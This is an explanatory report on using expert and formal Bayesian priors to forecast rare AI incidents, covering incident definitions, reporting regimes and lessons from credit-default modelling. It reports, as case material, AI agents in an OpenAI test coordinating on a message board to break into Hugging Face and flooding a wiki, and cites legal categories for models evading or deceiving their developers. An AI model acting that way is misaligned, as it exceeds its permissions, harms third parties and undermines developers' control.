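# Expert priors in forecasts of rare AI incidents: whether they help, and how to elicit and update them

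## How a prior combines with a handful of observed events

Forecasts of rare AI incidents estimate the probability of serious harms that AI systems have caused seldom or never, such as a mass killing that a chatbot helped to plan or an autonomous agent that its developer can no longer shut down. An insurer setting a premium, or a company deciding whether to release a model, may want such an estimate long before there are enough incidents to calculate it by counting. Forecasters usually use Bayesian statistics, starting from an assumption about how often the event happens, called a prior, and revising it as evidence comes in. The prior can come from experts or from a formal rule meant to add as little information as possible. This choice barely matters when the record holds hundreds of incidents, but it can determine the forecast when the record holds none or one.

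The obvious way to estimate an incident rate without a prior is to divide the number of incidents by the exposure, which is the amount of activity in which an incident could have occurred. If exposure is measured in developer-years (one company developing AI for one year), fifty developer-years without an incident give an estimated rate of 0/50, or zero. The forecast is then that the incident will never happen.

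Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, imagine a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without monitors. After six months and 100 patients, nobody has had a cardiac arrest. The risk is evidently low, but 100 patients cannot show that it is zero. The same problem arises in AI testing. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which tools failed at random at very low, preset rates. At a true rate of one failure per thousand trials, a batch of 50 trials has a 95% chance (0.999^50) of containing no failures. The experiment had 30 batches at each of its three lowest rates, and none of those 90 batches contained a failure.

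An estimated rate of zero also distorts later calculations that use it. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) adds up the risk that power plants and cables suddenly disconnect from an electricity grid. Some of them had not disconnected once in four years of records. A rate of zero would remove them from the total, however much power they carry, so the analysis gives each one a prior instead.

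A prior is a probability distribution for the unknown rate, fixed before the forecaster uses the data. Combining it with the data gives the posterior, an updated distribution for the same rate. The forecast is a predictive probability, which is the chance of a future event averaged over the posterior.

### The rule for events over time

The standard model for counts of rare events is the Poisson distribution. If incidents strike independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing n of them in exposure T is

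(λT)^n × e^(−λT) / n!

For the prior, the convenient choice is a Gamma distribution, written Gamma(a, b), whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ) and whose mean is a/b. Bayes' rule says to multiply the two. Dropping everything that does not contain λ leaves

λ^(a+n−1) × e^(−(b+T)λ)

which is another Gamma distribution. So the whole update comes down to two additions: n events in exposure T turn Gamma(a, b) into Gamma(a + n, b + T).

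This gives the two parameters a plain reading. The prior counts for as much as an imaginary record of a events in b units of exposure, and b is therefore the prior's strength. The posterior mean is (a + n)/(b + T), which can be rearranged as

b/(b+T) × (a/b) + T/(b+T) × (n/T)

This is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate, with weight b/(b+T) on the prior.

Suppose a Gamma(2, 200) prior represents an expert's opinion. Its mean is 0.01 incidents per developer-year, and it carries as much weight as 200 developer-years of data. After 50 developer-years of observation, the prior has 200/250, or 80%, of the weight in the updated estimate. The posterior mean is 2/250 = 0.008 if no incident occurred and 3/250 = 0.012, or 50% higher, if one did. The Jeffreys prior, a formal rule explained below, amounts to Gamma(0.5, 0) for this model. It gives 0.5/50 = 0.01 after no incident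 and 1.5/50 = 0.03, three times as high, after one.

If the record grows to 5,000 developer-years with 100 incidents, the estimated rate is 102/5,200 = 0.0196 incidents per developer-year with the expert prior and 100.5/5,000 = 0.0201 with the Jeffreys prior. That difference is too small to justify paying an expert.

The prior's influence fades mostly as incidents are observed. After zero incidents in T developer-years, the posterior mean is a/(b+T). As T grows, b stops mattering, but the estimate stays proportional to a. Suppose two experts' priors both have a strength of 200, but one expects a rate of 0.01 and the other 0.1, so a is 2 and 20 respectively. After 5,000 developer-years without an incident, both estimates are tiny, but one is still ten times the other. If the same period had brought 100 incidents, they would differ by less than a fifth.

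### The rule for separate trials

When exposure comes in countable trials, such as test runs or patients, each trial either produces the event or does not. The parallel rule for this case uses a Beta distribution for p, the probability of an event per trial. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and r events occur in m trials, the updated distribution is Beta(a + r, b + m − r), with mean (a + r)/(a + b + m). The prior's strength here is a + b, because the prior has the same weight as a events in a + b trials.

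Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give a medical example. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. An informative prior, which favours some rates because of what experts know, might take the old agent's risk of 0.0015 as its mean and put a 95% chance on the new agent's risk being below 0.0075. The Beta distribution that fits both judgements is Beta(0.042, 27.96), which carries as much weight as data from 28 patients. After the 167 patients without a reaction, its mean falls to 0.00022.

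A uniform prior, which treats every value of p from zero to one as equally likely, is Beta(1, 1). With this prior and the same 167 patients, the estimate of p is 1/169, or 0.0059. The new agent now looks about four times more dangerous than the old one, whereas under the previous prior it looked about seven times safer.

Winkler and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the informative prior, and they are surely right that the uniform one is absurd here, since it gives even odds that the agent harms more than half of all patients. But their own prior is also questionable. At the old agent's risk, there is a 78% chance that 167 patients in a row would have no reaction, so the data hardly distinguish the two agents. The sevenfold drop comes from the very small value of a. Beta(0.042, 27.96) puts roughly two-thirds of its probability on risks below one in a million. That strong belief came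 from the choice of curve and was not part of either of the two sensible judgements used to fit it.

A weaker prior shifts more in response to the same data, even when the data contain no events. *The Probability Approach to Default Probabilities* (Kiefer, 2007) compares a confident expert's prior for the default rate on bank loans, Beta(6.8, 647), with that of a hypothetical less confident expert, Beta(1.5, 150). Both experts expect a rate near 0.01. After 100 loans without a default, the confident expert's estimate falls to 0.0090 and the less confident expert's to 0.0060, while dividing defaults by loans gives zero.

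Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested prior strength directly in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*. They predicted how often an AI system would succeed on a benchmark after seeing between zero and 31 of its results. They built the prior mean from public results on other benchmarks and gave it a strength of two trials, so its weight after m results is 2/(2+m), or 6% after 31. They then reran the predictions on the same data with other settings and compared average squared error, where lower is better. The error was 0.200 with a strength of two, 0.229 with a strength of 32, and 0.208 with a strength of one half. Using results from other benchmarks to set the prior mean did not help, because a flat starting guess of 0.5 had a very slightly lower error, 0.1996.

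That counts against informative priors, but it comes from a problem where successes are common and 31 results provide a lot of information. Moving the prior mean from 0.1 to 0.9 changes Ergun and colleagues' prediction after 31 results by only 0.048. That is small for a success rate near one half, but for an incident with a 1% chance per trial, the same shift would be nearly five times the probability the forecaster wants to estimate.

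Both rules assume that events are independent, which Kiefer calls perhaps the most important practical weakness of the loan model, since defaults cluster in economic downturns. They also assume that the rate stays constant while exposure accumulates.

### Why "non-informative" is a convention

A forecaster who distrusts experts can use a non-informative prior, chosen by a formal rule to add as little information as possible. The oldest such rule, which goes back to Laplace, spreads the probability evenly. For a Poisson rate, this gives a Gamma(1, 0) prior. After zero incidents in fifty developer-years, the posterior mean is 1/50 = 0.02. That is double the 0.01 that the Jeffreys prior gives for the same evidence, although both priors are meant to add very little information.

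A uniform prior is meant to express ignorance, but its forecast depends on which quantity the forecaster treats as uniform. A forecaster who treats all rates between zero and one incident a year as equally likely gives a 90% chance that the average wait between incidents is under ten years. Someone who instead treats all average waits between one and 1,000 years as equally likely gives about a 99% chance that the average wait is more than eleven years. *Reflecting about Selecting Noninformative Priors* (2014) identifies this dependence on the choice of scale as the weakness that Jeffreys's rule, and later refinements of it, were meant to fix.

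Harold Jeffreys addressed this problem by deriving the prior from the model itself. His rule makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine the parameter. For a Poisson rate λ observed over exposure T, the Fisher information is T/λ, so the prior is proportional to 1/√λ. A forecaster who applies the rule to the rate and one who applies it to the waiting time reach the same conclusions, which is an advantage. But the prior still contains an assumption, because a density proportional to 1/√λ is uniform over the square root of the rate, and no fact about AI incidents favors that scale over others.

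Both priors are improper, meaning that their total over all positive rates is infinite instead of one. Statisticians still use such priors. Tasche (2011) explains in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* that the prior only has to express how plausible the candidate rates are relative to one another, and that the posterior can still be a proper distribution.

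With b at zero, the estimate after a record with no events is a/T, so for a given T it depends only on a. The uniform prior sets a to 1 and the Jeffreys prior sets it to 0.5. A third candidate sets it to 0, which again gives an estimated risk of zero. Quigley and colleagues recommend 2/(5m) after m trials without an event, which in effect sets a to 0.4. They derive this formula by minimising the largest expected error rather than by choosing a prior. A forecaster can also mix several priors or deliberately favour high rates, but still has to choose some value of a.

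Jeffreys seems to have moved from thinking of such priors as the unique representation of ignorance to thinking that people should choose them by convention (Kass and Wasserman, 1996, *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*). The statisticians Bernardo and Smith, whom the 2014 paper quotes, write, "There is no 'objective' prior that represents ignorance". The Jeffreys prior is still a fair baseline for an expert's prior to beat, because everyone who applies it to the same record gets the same number.

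### From a rate to the chance of an incident

Most people who ask for a forecast do not want a rate. They want to know how likely at least one incident is over some future exposure H. If the rate were known to be λ, the chance of no incident would be e^(−λH). The rate is not known, so the forecaster averages this over the posterior. Multiplying the posterior density by e^(−λH) only changes the exponent, from b+T to b+T+H, and the integral works out as ((b+T)/(b+T+H))^(a+n). The predictive probability of at least one incident is therefore

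1 − ((b+T)/(b+T+H))^(a+n)

For separate trials, the chance of at least one event in the next k trials is one minus the product of (b+m−r+i)/(a+b+m+i) for i from 0 to k−1.

After fifty developer-years without an incident, the three priors give these forecasts:

| Prior | Posterior mean rate | Chance of an incident in the next 10 developer-years | In the next 50 | In the next 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
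| Expert, Gamma(2, 200) | 0.008 | 7.5% | 31% | 89% |
| Jeffreys, Gamma(0.5, 0) | 0.010 | 8.7% | 29% | 70% |
| Uniform, Gamma(1, 0) | 0.020 | 17% | 50% | 91% |

The expert prior has a lower mean rate than the Jeffreys prior. Its forecast is lower over ten developer-years but much higher over 500, with the two forecasts crossing at about 38. This happens because the Jeffreys posterior keeps substantial probability on rates very close to zero, at which there would probably be no incident even over a long period. An expert prior with a = 2 gives such rates almost no probability. Its long-horizon forecast depends heavily on that assumption, and a short record without incidents provides little evidence for or against it.

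The table also shows why a forecaster should not treat the posterior mean as the true rate. Doing that with the Jeffreys mean of 0.01 over fifty developer-years gives 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, where the correct figure is 29%.

For a single further trial the shortcut is exact, because the predictive probability is the posterior mean. Winkler and colleagues apply this to the newborn daughter of one of them, Smith. She was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Dividing zero false positives by the number of trials gives a false-positive rate of zero, which would make it certain that the child was ill. A common cautious substitute, the "Rule of Three", takes three divided by the number of trials as an upper limit, and using that limit as the rate lowers the chance of illness to about 2%. With a prior based on medical advice, Beta(1, 999),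 the posterior mean is 1 in 14,000 and the chance of illness is about 5%. The Rule of Three was meant to be cautious, but by overstating the false-positive rate it understated the chance that the child was ill.

### Ranking well and being right about the level

Forecasts can succeed or fail in two separate ways, and a prior affects them differently. Discrimination is how well forecasts rank likelier cases above less likely ones. Calibration is whether events given a probability of, say, 10% happen about 10% of the time. Suppose that 10 out of 100 developers have an incident next year:

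- A forecaster who gives all 100 developers a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated and has no discrimination at all.
- A forecaster who gives those ten developers 2% and the other ninety 1% ranks them perfectly but expects about one incident where ten occur.

If every developer has the same exposure and the forecaster applies one prior to all of them, the prior can shift the level of the estimates but not their ranking, because the developer with more incidents always gets the higher estimate. When exposure differs, the prior can also change the ranking. Suppose one kind of AI product has had 1 incident in 10 product-years and another has had 8 in 100. Dividing incidents by product-years gives 0.10 for the first and 0.08 for the second. With a Gamma(2, 200) prior, the estimates become 0.014 and 0.033, and the second product now ranks as riskier, because a single incident in a short record is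 weak evidence.

Ergun and colleagues measured calibration by sorting predictions into ten bins and averaging the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. The average gap was 0.24 with the prior alone and 0.06 after 31 results. A forecaster of serious AI incidents may have to rely almost entirely on the prior for years.

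## Defining the incident and counting the exposure

A prior for an incident rate is meaningless until the forecaster defines both the event and the unit of exposure. Suppose two experts each expect one "serious AI incident" a year, but one is thinking of a suicide that a chatbot encouraged and the other of a cyberattack that blacks out a city. The average of their answers isn't a prior for either event. Two other experts might share every belief about AI and still give rates of 300 and 0.01 a year because they set different thresholds for what counts as an incident.

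### What a definition has to settle

A usable definition needs a threshold of harm, a test of AI's causal role, a time window and a source for settling disputes. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue whose editors number each incident, has several candidates for attacks planned with a chatbot's help. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026. They include a mass shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT allegedly helped to plan, a stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, that injured three pupils, and a teenager's attempt to stab a police officer in Tira, Israel.

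If the threshold is one injury, the shooting and the Finnish stabbing qualify. If it is ten deaths, nothing does.

The causal test is harder to write. All three attackers reportedly or allegedly consulted ChatGPT, so a test of mere use would include all three. A test that requires the attack to have depended on the chatbot may exclude all of them, since nobody can rerun the events without it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which followed a workshop with 22 experts. Historical records often show that an incident happened but not what the AI contributed, and the common trackers of software vulnerabilities typically omit AI's role even when other sources confirm it.

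The time window matters because incidents can enter a database long after they happen. All three attacks took place between March and May 2025, and the database added them about a year later. A count of 2025's attacks taken from it at the end of that year would have missed all three. The definition therefore has to state whether an incident is counted by the date it happened or the date it was entered, and how long the forecaster will wait for late reports.

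Stating that "experts will judge" is not enough to settle disputes. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a trial in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports on ten incidents and rated the severity of the harm using written criteria. Their agreement was 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The sample is small, but most forecasters will give their judges less guidance and information than these reviewers had.

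A definition that meets all four needs might read: during 2027, an attack kills at least ten people, and a court record or police statement published by the end of 2028 shows that the attacker used a chatbot to plan it. An expert who would define the incident differently can still give a rate for this definition.

### Thresholds in use

SB 53, California's September 2025 law on advanced AI, has one of the highest thresholds. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The incident must also come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical,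 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. A mass shooting planned with a chatbot's advice appears to fall outside all three, even if it kills more than 50 people.

The threshold of 50 people is also a choice. An earlier draft set it at more than 100, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. If incidents twice as deadly are half as common, lowering the threshold from 100 to 50 doubles the rate a forecaster has to estimate.

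Other definitions have a much lower threshold. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) applies the EU AI Act's "serious incident" category to a recent case. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) separates incidents from hazards in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

| Class | Harm required | AI's role |
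|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe as in SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage | A frontier model materially contributes in one of three ways |
| EU serious incident | A death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | An AI system leads to the harm, directly or indirectly |
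| OECD incident | Any injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | An AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to the harm, directly or indirectly |
| OECD hazard | None | An AI system could plausibly lead to an incident |

A low threshold gives the forecaster more data, and a high one keeps the data close to the harm of interest. If the forecaster estimates the rate of all incidents and multiplies it by the fraction that are catastrophic, the smaller incidents can add nothing to the estimate. Suppose a database gains 300 incidents a year and none of its first 1,500 was a catastrophe. With the Jeffreys prior for separate trials, Beta(0.5, 0.5), the estimated catastrophic fraction is 0.5/1,501, and multiplying by 300 gives about 0.1 catastrophes a year. Those incidents took five years to collect, and the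 Jeffreys estimate from five years without a catastrophe is 0.5/5, which is also 0.1 a year.

Small incidents help forecast large ones only if the forecaster knows something about how the two are related, for example that attacks with ten victims are about a tenth as common as attacks with one. Such knowledge is more plausible when the small incidents work the same way as the large ones, and many do not. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, 329 of the 426 incidents of malicious use are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and a forecaster worried about bioweapons learns almost nothing from more scams. Lowering the harm threshold while keeping the mechanism fixed is usually better, so that a forecast of mass killings draws on all attacks planned with a chatbot and ignores the scams.

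### What the incident collections record

The AI Incident Database is the usual source for trends. Its numbering had passed 1,780 by early December 2026, according to an entry in the database's *Large language model developers*. The security consultancy RockCyber quotes annual totals from Stanford's AI Index of 233 incidents in 2024, up 56% from the year before, and 362 in 2025. Such totals change because the database keeps adding incidents from past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

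The pace of additions depends heavily on where the editors look. Atherton (2025), an earlier *AI Incident Roundup*, covered 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025. The next three roundups covered 108, 109 and 148. At least 15 of those 148 concern Kosovo, which has under two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and searched back through the local press. The August to October roundup describes similar searches of Balkan news sources. Atherton says explicitly that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurred.

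The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is nearly ten times larger, with about 17,048 entries in mid-September 2026, because software compiles it from the world's news and it includes hazards. One recent entry listed as a hazard is a bank chief executive's warning that AI might cost jobs. A language model classifies each news event as an incident, a hazard or neither. The OECD changed the method in November 2024 and is still reclassifying older entries. The monitor is likely to record articles that appear more than four days after an event as a separate event, so it can count the same story more than once.

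MIT's tracker comes from running a language model on the AI Incident Database's reports, so it is not a third source, and a trend that appears in both is not independently confirmed. Only 2% of the incidents in the tracker took place before the AI system's release. This reveals a gap in the data, because outsiders rarely see a developer's own tests, where a model might first escape control.

Companies can also change the count by deciding to disclose incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more at once, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a jump that month, regardless of when the behaviour took place.

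### Reporting duties by late 2026

Mandatory reporting could eventually produce better data than the news does. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include loss of control of a model, and tampering with or theft of its weights, if someone dies or is hurt. One kind of event counts even without harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so materially raises catastrophic risk. According to another analysis for the California Assembly, legislators had narrowed some of the other categories to events that result in harm.

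Forecasters will see little of this, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They think California still has to make sure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act also includes a reporting duty.

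In the EU, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". China's rules concern content and misuse more than harm. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), generative-AI providers there must promptly inform the authorities when they detect illegal content or misuse, and deepfake services have a similar duty. Adding Chinese reports to Californian ones would give a total with no clear meaning.

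Even within one regime, the count depends on how companies interpret the reporting threshold, and a cautious company will file more reports than a bold one for the same conduct. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission about a dormant German wiki that its agents had filled with their own messages. Hennis finds it hard to fit this into the Act's definition, since nobody died, infrastructure kept running and property damage was slight.

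### Correcting for incidents nobody reports

If people record a fraction q of incidents, reports arrive at the rate q × λ, where λ is the true rate. Three reports in 10 units of exposure give a reported rate of 0.3 per unit. The true rate is then 0.5 per unit if people record 60% of incidents, and 1.5 if they record 20%.

The correction reduces the exposure in the Gamma updating rule. If each incident has the same independent chance q of reaching the record, n reports in exposure T update Gamma(a, b) to Gamma(a + n, b + qT). When q is 20%, fifty developer-years without a reported incident count as ten. The Jeffreys estimate then rises from 0.01 to 0.05 incidents per developer-year, while the estimate from the expert prior used earlier, Gamma(2, 200), rises only from 0.008 to 0.0095.

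A longer record does not separate the reporting probability q from the true incident rate λ, because the number of reports depends only on their product. A forecaster who cannot tell whether q is 20% or 60% will still be unsure of λ by a factor of three after a century of data. As incidents accumulate, an expert's opinion about λ loses influence, but an opinion about q does not. Experts may therefore be more useful for estimating q than λ.

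Estimating q separately requires a search for missed incidents. Atherton's search in Kosovo was an informal example, and its results suggest that q is low for harms reported only in smaller languages. Comparing two collections could also help estimate q. If they were compiled independently and one contained 30 of the 100 incidents in the other, it would probably contain about 30% of all incidents. But the existing collections draw on much of the same news, so their overlap would make q look higher than it is.

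The value of q also differs by type of event. Almost every mass killing reaches the news, but the killer's chat logs may not. If the definition requires proof of AI's role, q is the chance that the event becomes known multiplied by the chance that AI's role then becomes known.

### A forecast of the database's own growth

One team of forecasters fitted a Poisson regression to the AI Incident Database's annual totals, giving recent years more weight and allowing the trend to change in 2021. Their 90% interval for 2030 runs from about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents, which they describe as a 6 to 11-fold rise in five years. They calculated that rise from 215 incidents, which their table gives as the total for 2024. Measured from their 2025 median of 302, the rise would be 4 to 8-fold.

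They tested the model by predicting the totals for 2022, 2023 and 2024 from earlier data. The predictions were too low each year (91 against an actual 98, 120 against 149, and 204 against 215), but their average error was 15.7, compared with 26.4 for a simple extrapolation. The intervals covered all three totals. This is weak evidence of calibration because the team had adjusted the intervals' width using those same years.

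This is a reasonable forecast of the database. The AI Index totals grew by 55% in 2025, and five years at that pace would be a ninefold rise, so the forecast is mostly an extrapolation of recent growth. It is much less informative about harm. Records could rise ninefold with no change in the risk per use if AI use tripled and each incident became three times as likely to reach the database. The team acknowledge that they are forecasting recorded incidents, and that one person compiled half of the reports.

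Incidents in the OECD's monitor have fallen as a share of all AI news, as we would expect if much of the growth in their count came from growth in coverage. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* also tracks each theme by its share of coverage. But shares would not reveal a real rise in harm if other AI news grew just as fast. The available evidence does not show how much of the trend comes from reporting and how much from harm, and the 6 to 11-fold figure is not a suitable basis for a prior on catastrophes.

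### Units of exposure

The unit of exposure should be the one for which the rate is most nearly constant, because the Poisson model assumes that it is.

| Unit | Events it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-years | Events that depend on a company's security or decisions, such as theft of a model | Ignores growth in how much AI each company runs |
| Agent-hours | Autonomous agents escaping control | Only the companies know the totals, and agents that interact are not independent |
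| Queries | Misuse of chatbots | Nearly all queries carry no risk, so the total can grow without any more attackers |

The choice of exposure unit can matter more than the choice of prior. Suppose ten developers have one incident between them in a year when their agents run for 1 million hours, and one more the next year, when the agents run for 10 million. They plan 100 million hours for the third year. If we measure exposure in developer-years, the rate has been steady at 0.1, and the forecast for the third year is one incident. If we measure it in agent-hours, there have been two incidents in 11 million hours, and the forecast is about 18.

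Two incidents are too few to show which unit is right. The forecaster has to judge whether the danger grows with use, which is another question where expert judgment may be more informative than the data. Until experts have answered it, the forecaster should make the forecast in both units and publish the difference. Any unit tied to use also requires a forecast of future use, which adds uncertainty that developer-years mostly avoid.

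### One break-in or 700

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the episode for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 took part in the break-in.

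If this counts as one incident in fifty developer-years, the expert prior gives a rate of 0.012 per developer-year, as in the earlier example. If it counts as 700 incidents, the rate is 702/250, or 2.8. The difference between these rates is larger than any plausible disagreement between experts.

Counting agents is misleading because they did not act independently. If there were 20,000 agents, 3.5% of them joined the attack. Had each made a separate choice, there would be a 97% chance of at least one attacker among the next 100 agents anyone launched. But the attack grew out of projects that the agents organised on the message board, so there might have been anywhere from no attackers to thousands, depending on whether there was a board and how active it was. This was one outbreak, so a forecaster should count outbreaks, with launches or agent-hours as the exposure, and estimate their size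 separately. Nuclear analysts face a similar choice over whether to count Fukushima as one accident or three.

It is also uncertain which incidents belong to the outbreak. Wijk and colleagues left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which might be parts of the same event or separate ones. The OECD's monitor combines the break-in, the agents' use of a public wiki and an unrelated copyright lawsuit in a single entry. By the end of September, *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) also covered incidents at Google, Anthropic and Meta, some of which may have come to light only because the break-in had made people look.

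The legal count is also unsettled. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California decided the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it was reportable in the EU. On these readings, the same event would be in the EU's official count but not in California's. A forecaster who had not chosen between those definitions by June 2026 could have picked whichever one made the forecast look right afterwards.

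## What credit-default forecasts show about expert priors and horizons

The international capital rules known as Basel II require any bank that uses its own risk estimates to estimate default probabilities, even for loans that hardly ever default. But if 1% of loans of some type default in a year, a bank with 100 of them has a 37% chance of seeing no defaults. Lenders therefore have to choose a prior, much as forecasters of AI incidents do, but lenders can also check the result against decades of dated defaults.

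Those decades have produced little evidence on expert priors. Kiefer questioned a real expert but did not compare the resulting estimates with later defaults. The studies below that made that comparison took their priors from data or assumed them.

### One expert's prior for a loan portfolio

The confident expert in Kiefer's loan example was a real person with long experience of the industry. The loans were of middling risk, roughly equivalent to a BBB rating from Standard & Poor's. Kiefer first asked for the median default probability, and the expert said 0.01. Kiefer then asked what the median would be if the true value were below 0.01, and the expert said 0.0075. For values above 0.01, the expert said 0.0125. These two answers are the quartiles, so the expert thought it as likely as not that the default probability was between 0.75% and 1.25%.

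Beta(6.8, 647) fits all three answers closely. This prior counts as much as data on about 654 loans, so a record of 100 loans gets only 13% of the weight. If five of those 100 loans default, the confident expert's estimate rises from 0.0104 to 0.0157. The less confident expert's estimate rises to 0.0258, and dividing defaults by loans gives 0.05. If 50 of 1,000 loans default, which is also 5%, the confident expert's estimate still rises only to 0.0343.

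Kiefer argues for using such a prior mainly because it is coherent. Someone whose probabilities break the rules of probability can end up committed to a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Banks already accept this reasoning about which loans will default, and Kiefer argues that it applies equally to the unknown default probability. *The Bayesian approach to default risk*, a guide that combines an expert's prior with default rates from the rating agency Moody's for 1999 to 2009, also names the coherent use of expert information as the main advantage.

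The estimates are also stable, but neither coherence nor stability makes them accurate. A coherent expert can be wrong by a factor of ten, and a strong prior keeps the estimate stable even if the prior is wrong. Under the expert's own prior, the chance of five or more defaults among 100 loans is just under 1%. Someone who saw five might well start to doubt the expert, but the updating rule treats most of the excess as chance.

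It is possible to calculate how accurate the expert has to be for the prior to help. Suppose the true default probability is p, the prior mean is μ, and the data get weight w after m independent loans. The expected squared error of the estimate is

((1 − w) × (μ − p))² + w² × p(1 − p)/m

The first term is the error from trusting a mistaken prior, and the second is the error from trusting a small sample. The square root of the total gives the typical error. After 100 loans, it is as follows:

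| True default probability | Confident expert | Less confident expert | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0082 | 0.0055 | 0.0058 |
| 0.01 | 0.0014 | 0.0040 | 0.0110 |
| 0.03 | 0.0171 | 0.0139 | 0.0175 |
| 0.05 | 0.0345 | 0.0257 | 0.0220 |

If the expert is right, the confident prior cuts the typical error to an eighth of what the Jeffreys prior gives. Its error remains smaller as long as the true default rate is between about 0.0025 and 0.031, or from a quarter of the expert's mean to three times it. That range is generous for someone who has watched such loans for years. Outside it, the confident prior gives the larger error, and at a true rate of 0.05 its estimate would typically be too low by more than three percentage points.

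For loans that rarely default, *Probability of default calibration for low default portfolios* (Venter, 2016) proposes both an informative prior, a Pareto distribution, and an uninformative one, the Jeffreys prior. The calculation above suggests that neither kind can be better in every case, because the result depends on how wrong the expert is, which we can't learn without outcomes.

### Forecasts for 2,432 American firms

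In *Particle MCMC in Forecasting Frailty-Correlated Default Models with Expert Opinion*, Nguyen (2023) tests whether adding expert opinion improves forecasts of corporate default. The data cover 2,432 American nonfinancial firms from January 1980 to June 2019 and include 412 defaults, 272 of which were bankruptcies.

The model gives each firm its own default rate each month:

λ = exp(κ₁z₁ + κ₂z₂ + … + ξh)

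The z's are a constant and seven variables an analyst can look up. Two describe the economy: the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills and the past year's return on the S&P 500. The other five describe the firm: its size, profitability, debts relative to assets, share return over the past year, and "distance to default", which measures how far its assets exceed its liabilities relative to how much those assets fluctuate. The κ's are coefficients that set how much each z matters.

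The last term, h, is a hidden factor that raises or lowers every firm's default rate at once. It drifts at random but keeps returning to its average. Analysts added such factors because defaults cluster more than observed economic conditions explain. Das, Duffie and colleagues (2007), in *Common Failings*, had used American data from 1979 to 2004 to reject a model in which observed factors alone link one firm's default to another's.

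Nguyen fitted the model twice, once with a uniform prior on the coefficients and once with a "subjective" prior, a normal distribution with chosen means and variances. To test the forecasts, Nguyen divided the firms into equal estimation and evaluation groups, estimated the coefficients on data from 1981 to 2011, and forecast defaults from 2012 to 2018.

The score was the accuracy ratio, a measure of discrimination. To calculate it, an analyst ranks the firms from highest to lowest forecast risk, works down the list, and plots the share of defaulters found so far against the share of firms checked. A random ordering gives roughly a diagonal line, and a good forecast gives a curve well above it. The accuracy ratio is the area between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the same area for a perfect ordering. It is 100% if every defaulter comes before every survivor and around zero if the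 order is random.

A simpler way to calculate the accuracy ratio is to take all possible pairs of one defaulter and one survivor, double the share in which the forecast rated the defaulter as riskier, and subtract one. If two firms out of ten default, and the forecast had ranked them riskiest and fourth riskiest, 14 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, so the accuracy ratio is 2 × 14/16 − 1, or 75%.

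Nguyen's average accuracy ratios, in per cent, include an ordinary logistic regression for comparison:

| Horizon | Logistic regression | Hidden-factor model, uniform prior | Hidden-factor model, subjective prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 82.14 | 95.00 | 96.05 |
| 2 years | 73.33 | 85.23 | 86.32 |
| 3 years | 70.93 | 83.18 | 84.71 |

The choice of prior changes the score by 1 to 1.5 points. Moving from a one-year to a three-year horizon lowers it by more than 11 points, and replacing the hidden-factor model with logistic regression lowers it by about the same amount. On these figures, forecasters should put extra time into the model rather than the prior.

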